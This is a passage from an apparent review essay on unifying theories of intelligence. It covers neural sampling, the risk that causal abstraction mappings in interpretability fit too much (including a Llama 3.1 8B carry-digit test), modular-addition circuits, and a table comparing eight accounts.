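Suppose the "canteen" neuron has $b = -\ln 4$ and a connection of strength $2 \ln 4$ from a neuron that detects clattering. In silence the "canteen" neuron's potential is $-\ln 4$ and it is on 20 per cent of the time. When plates clatter, its potential rises to $\ln 4$ and it is on 80 per cent of the time, as Bayes' rule requires.

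This step creates its own problem. Standard sampling methods are reversible, which means that in the long run each move happens as often as its opposite. *Probabilistic inference in discrete spaces can be implemented into networks* explains that a neuron can't immediately undo a spike, because it has to go through a recovery period first. Buesing and colleagues therefore had to prove that an irreversible method also gives the right probabilities.

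The simple formula also handles only pairwise dependencies between variables. If the clatter could come from a canteen or from a passing trolley, the three variables generally depend on one another jointly. *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks* gives network designs for such cases, some of which add auxiliary neurons. Boltzmann distributions also require connections of equal strength in both directions, which real neurons often lack.

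For causal abstraction, the most important loss is about timing. Two networks can have the same neurons on and behave differently a moment later, because in one of them the effect of a spike is about to end. Setting $z_k$ to 1 in the procedure therefore corresponds to many different changes in the network. These changes have the same long-run effects but different immediate ones, so matching interventions would require comparing probabilities over time. The general theory by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leaves probability out. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect much of the framework to generalise, but its most developed version doesn't yet cover the example that Abbas and colleagues chose.

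Buesing and colleagues proved that neurons could sample in this way, but they did not prove that neurons do. *Multi state neurons* (2025) describes Bayesian accounts as very successful at the levels of problem and procedure but not yet decisively tested in neurons.

### Mappings that fit too much

With a long enough codebook, we could read a railway timetable as a sonnet, but the sonnet would come from the codebook, not the timetable. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to early theories of computation, arguing that if any mapping between an object's physical states and a program's states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program.

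Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction has this problem too. If we put no limit on mappings, every network implements every procedure for its task. The proof assumes that:

- we could list the possible inputs;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to every output;
- the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order;
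- the network gets the task right.

The last assumption mattered little in practice. The team used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Language models with random connections can't do this, yet a flexible mapping made them match a procedure for it on 100 per cent of the swaps. An untrained network still responds differently to different sentences, so a powerful mapping can identify the sentence from the response and carry out the rest of the procedure itself.

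A researcher who allows every mapping would find whatever they looked for, so an obvious remedy is to allow only simple ones, such as rotations. With rotations, the match improved as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the mapping was picking up something the model had learned. But some networks don't store information in a form that a rotation can isolate. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks that record a symbol's place in a sequence by the size of their activity rather than its direction, and a researcher who allowed only rotations would miss this.

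Simple mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for a rule that English doesn't have, in which men take singular verbs and women plural ones. They found it using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One direction in the model's activity distinguished men from women, and another made a plural verb more likely. The mapping joined the two, although connecting them serves no purpose in the model.

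*Parasite Features* also describes a more worrying case, because the procedure was plausible. The model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a mapping seemed to find the part of its activity that stores the carried 1. Copying the value of that part from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team removed that part, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. The model may have compensated for the loss, but more likely it hardly used this part for addition. So passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient.

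*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an exact rule for one part of the problem. Suppose each concept has its own block of coordinates. We can recode the values inside a block in any reversible way, and move coordinates to new positions, without spoiling any abstraction built on the blocks, but any recoding that mixes blocks spoils at least one such abstraction. For example, suppose we have two on-off variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace $x_1$ with $y_1$, which is 1 when they differ. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $x_2$ into $y_1$, so it no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. Researchers can use the rule to tell which recodings are safe once they have the right blocks, but finding those blocks is the harder problem.

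Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the generous definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains something. In their view, a good explanation predicts what the system will do with new inputs. For instance, a child who really compares relations should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This requirement is the best remedy so far. The mapping for untrained models would not have met it, because the mapping's accuracy was low when the names in the test differed from those used to fit it.

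A workable rule could combine these remedies by requiring researchers to decide in advance which mappings are allowed, test the one they select on new kinds of input, and check that removing the relevant part of the system damages the ability. They can do all this with an artificial network, since they can set every unit exactly, but in a brain they can reach only some of the cells.

### Predictions that carry over

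A unifying account should let researchers derive a prediction from one kind of system and test it on another, with every number fixed in advance. Otherwise, it might be several theories under one name. Even comparing two networks can require choosing the right level of description.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn to add as we do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Earlier studies had found circuits that seemed to work differently from one another. The paper describes them all as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact form, we divide each number by 3 and by 4 and keep only the remainders. Nine leaves 0 and 1, and five leaves 2 and 1. Adding the matching remainders gives 2 and 2, and two o'clock is the only hour with those remainders. A unifying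 account should let researchers predict, for example, whether this procedure also appears in systems that aren't artificial networks.

Finally, the account has to be falsifiable, and its defenders and critics have to be able to agree before an experiment which result would refute which claim. Rules connecting the levels would help with this. If people's estimates didn't improve when they had longer to think, that would count against sampling, but Bayes' rule could still describe the problem. Neurons that responded identically every time would count against Buesing's circuit, but the brain might still sample in some other way.

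### How the candidates compare

None of the main candidates meets all six requirements.

| Account | Domain | Measurable | Limits | Rules between levels | Carries over | Can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Free energy | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Reward | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Resource rationality | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
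| Theories of network learning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Soar and ACT-R | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Centaur | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fagan's physical theory | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Some of these entries are open to dispute:

- Universal intelligence can't fail because it is a definition, though people may still find it unhelpful.
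- Free energy has a clear domain, but one that takes in a great many things nobody considers intelligent. It gets "partly" for levels because Isomura's team tied beliefs to firing and connections in small cultured networks.
- Reward gets "partly" for carrying over because a learning rule from machine learning helped to explain dopamine signals in animals. That success supports the rule more than the claim that reward is enough for intelligence.
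- Resource rationality derives a procedure from a problem and its costs but doesn't continue down to neurons. The anchoring experiments tested only people.
- Theories of network learning deal with data and size better than with energy, and they may not apply to brains that learn by another method.
- ACT-R can fail because its equation for memory rules out some results. The Common Model's link to the brain stops at large regions.
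- Centaur's predictions can fail, but no particular claim about the mind fails with them. Rosenbloom points out a trade-off here. The design of such a network fits in a few equations, but training fills it with numbers that follow no obvious laws. Soar and ACT-R are harder to write as equations, but the knowledge they use is easier to read.
- Fagan's theory includes an energy limit, but brains use so much more energy than Landauer's minimum that the limit explains little about them.

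No account fully meets the requirement for rules between levels. Causal abstraction can't meet it alone, because it only tests a procedure that researchers have already proposed.

### Settling for translations

Abbas and colleagues don't expect one framework to work for every kind of intelligence. One of their working groups looked instead for a "Rosetta Stone", a set of translations between theories. This goal is more modest, and researchers have already made some progress towards it. For example, they can rewrite a reward as a preference in active inference, and treat a search through memory as foraging.

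The comparison with the Rosetta Stone is a little optimistic. The stone helped scholars read Egyptian because it carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek. Two theories of intelligence may differ in content, in which case a translation between them has to leave something out. Abbas and colleagues see working out what a translation keeps and loses as a major unsolved problem. In the chain from Bayes' rule to neurons, each step lost something different. A researcher who knew only the two ends of the chain could easily blame the neurons for an error caused by taking too few samples.

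A common theory would also reduce the number of translations needed to connect the eight accounts in the table from 28, one for each pair, to eight. Researchers could save work by translating through an intermediate theory, but they would lose something at every step.

Stopping at translations would be reasonable if intelligence is several things, since each local theory could keep its own terms and still learn from the others. But when two theories disagree about the same case, a translation can clarify the disagreement but not resolve it. Translations also cover only existing theories. If engineers built a new kind of agent, nobody could use the translations to predict its behaviour until they knew which of those theories applied to it.
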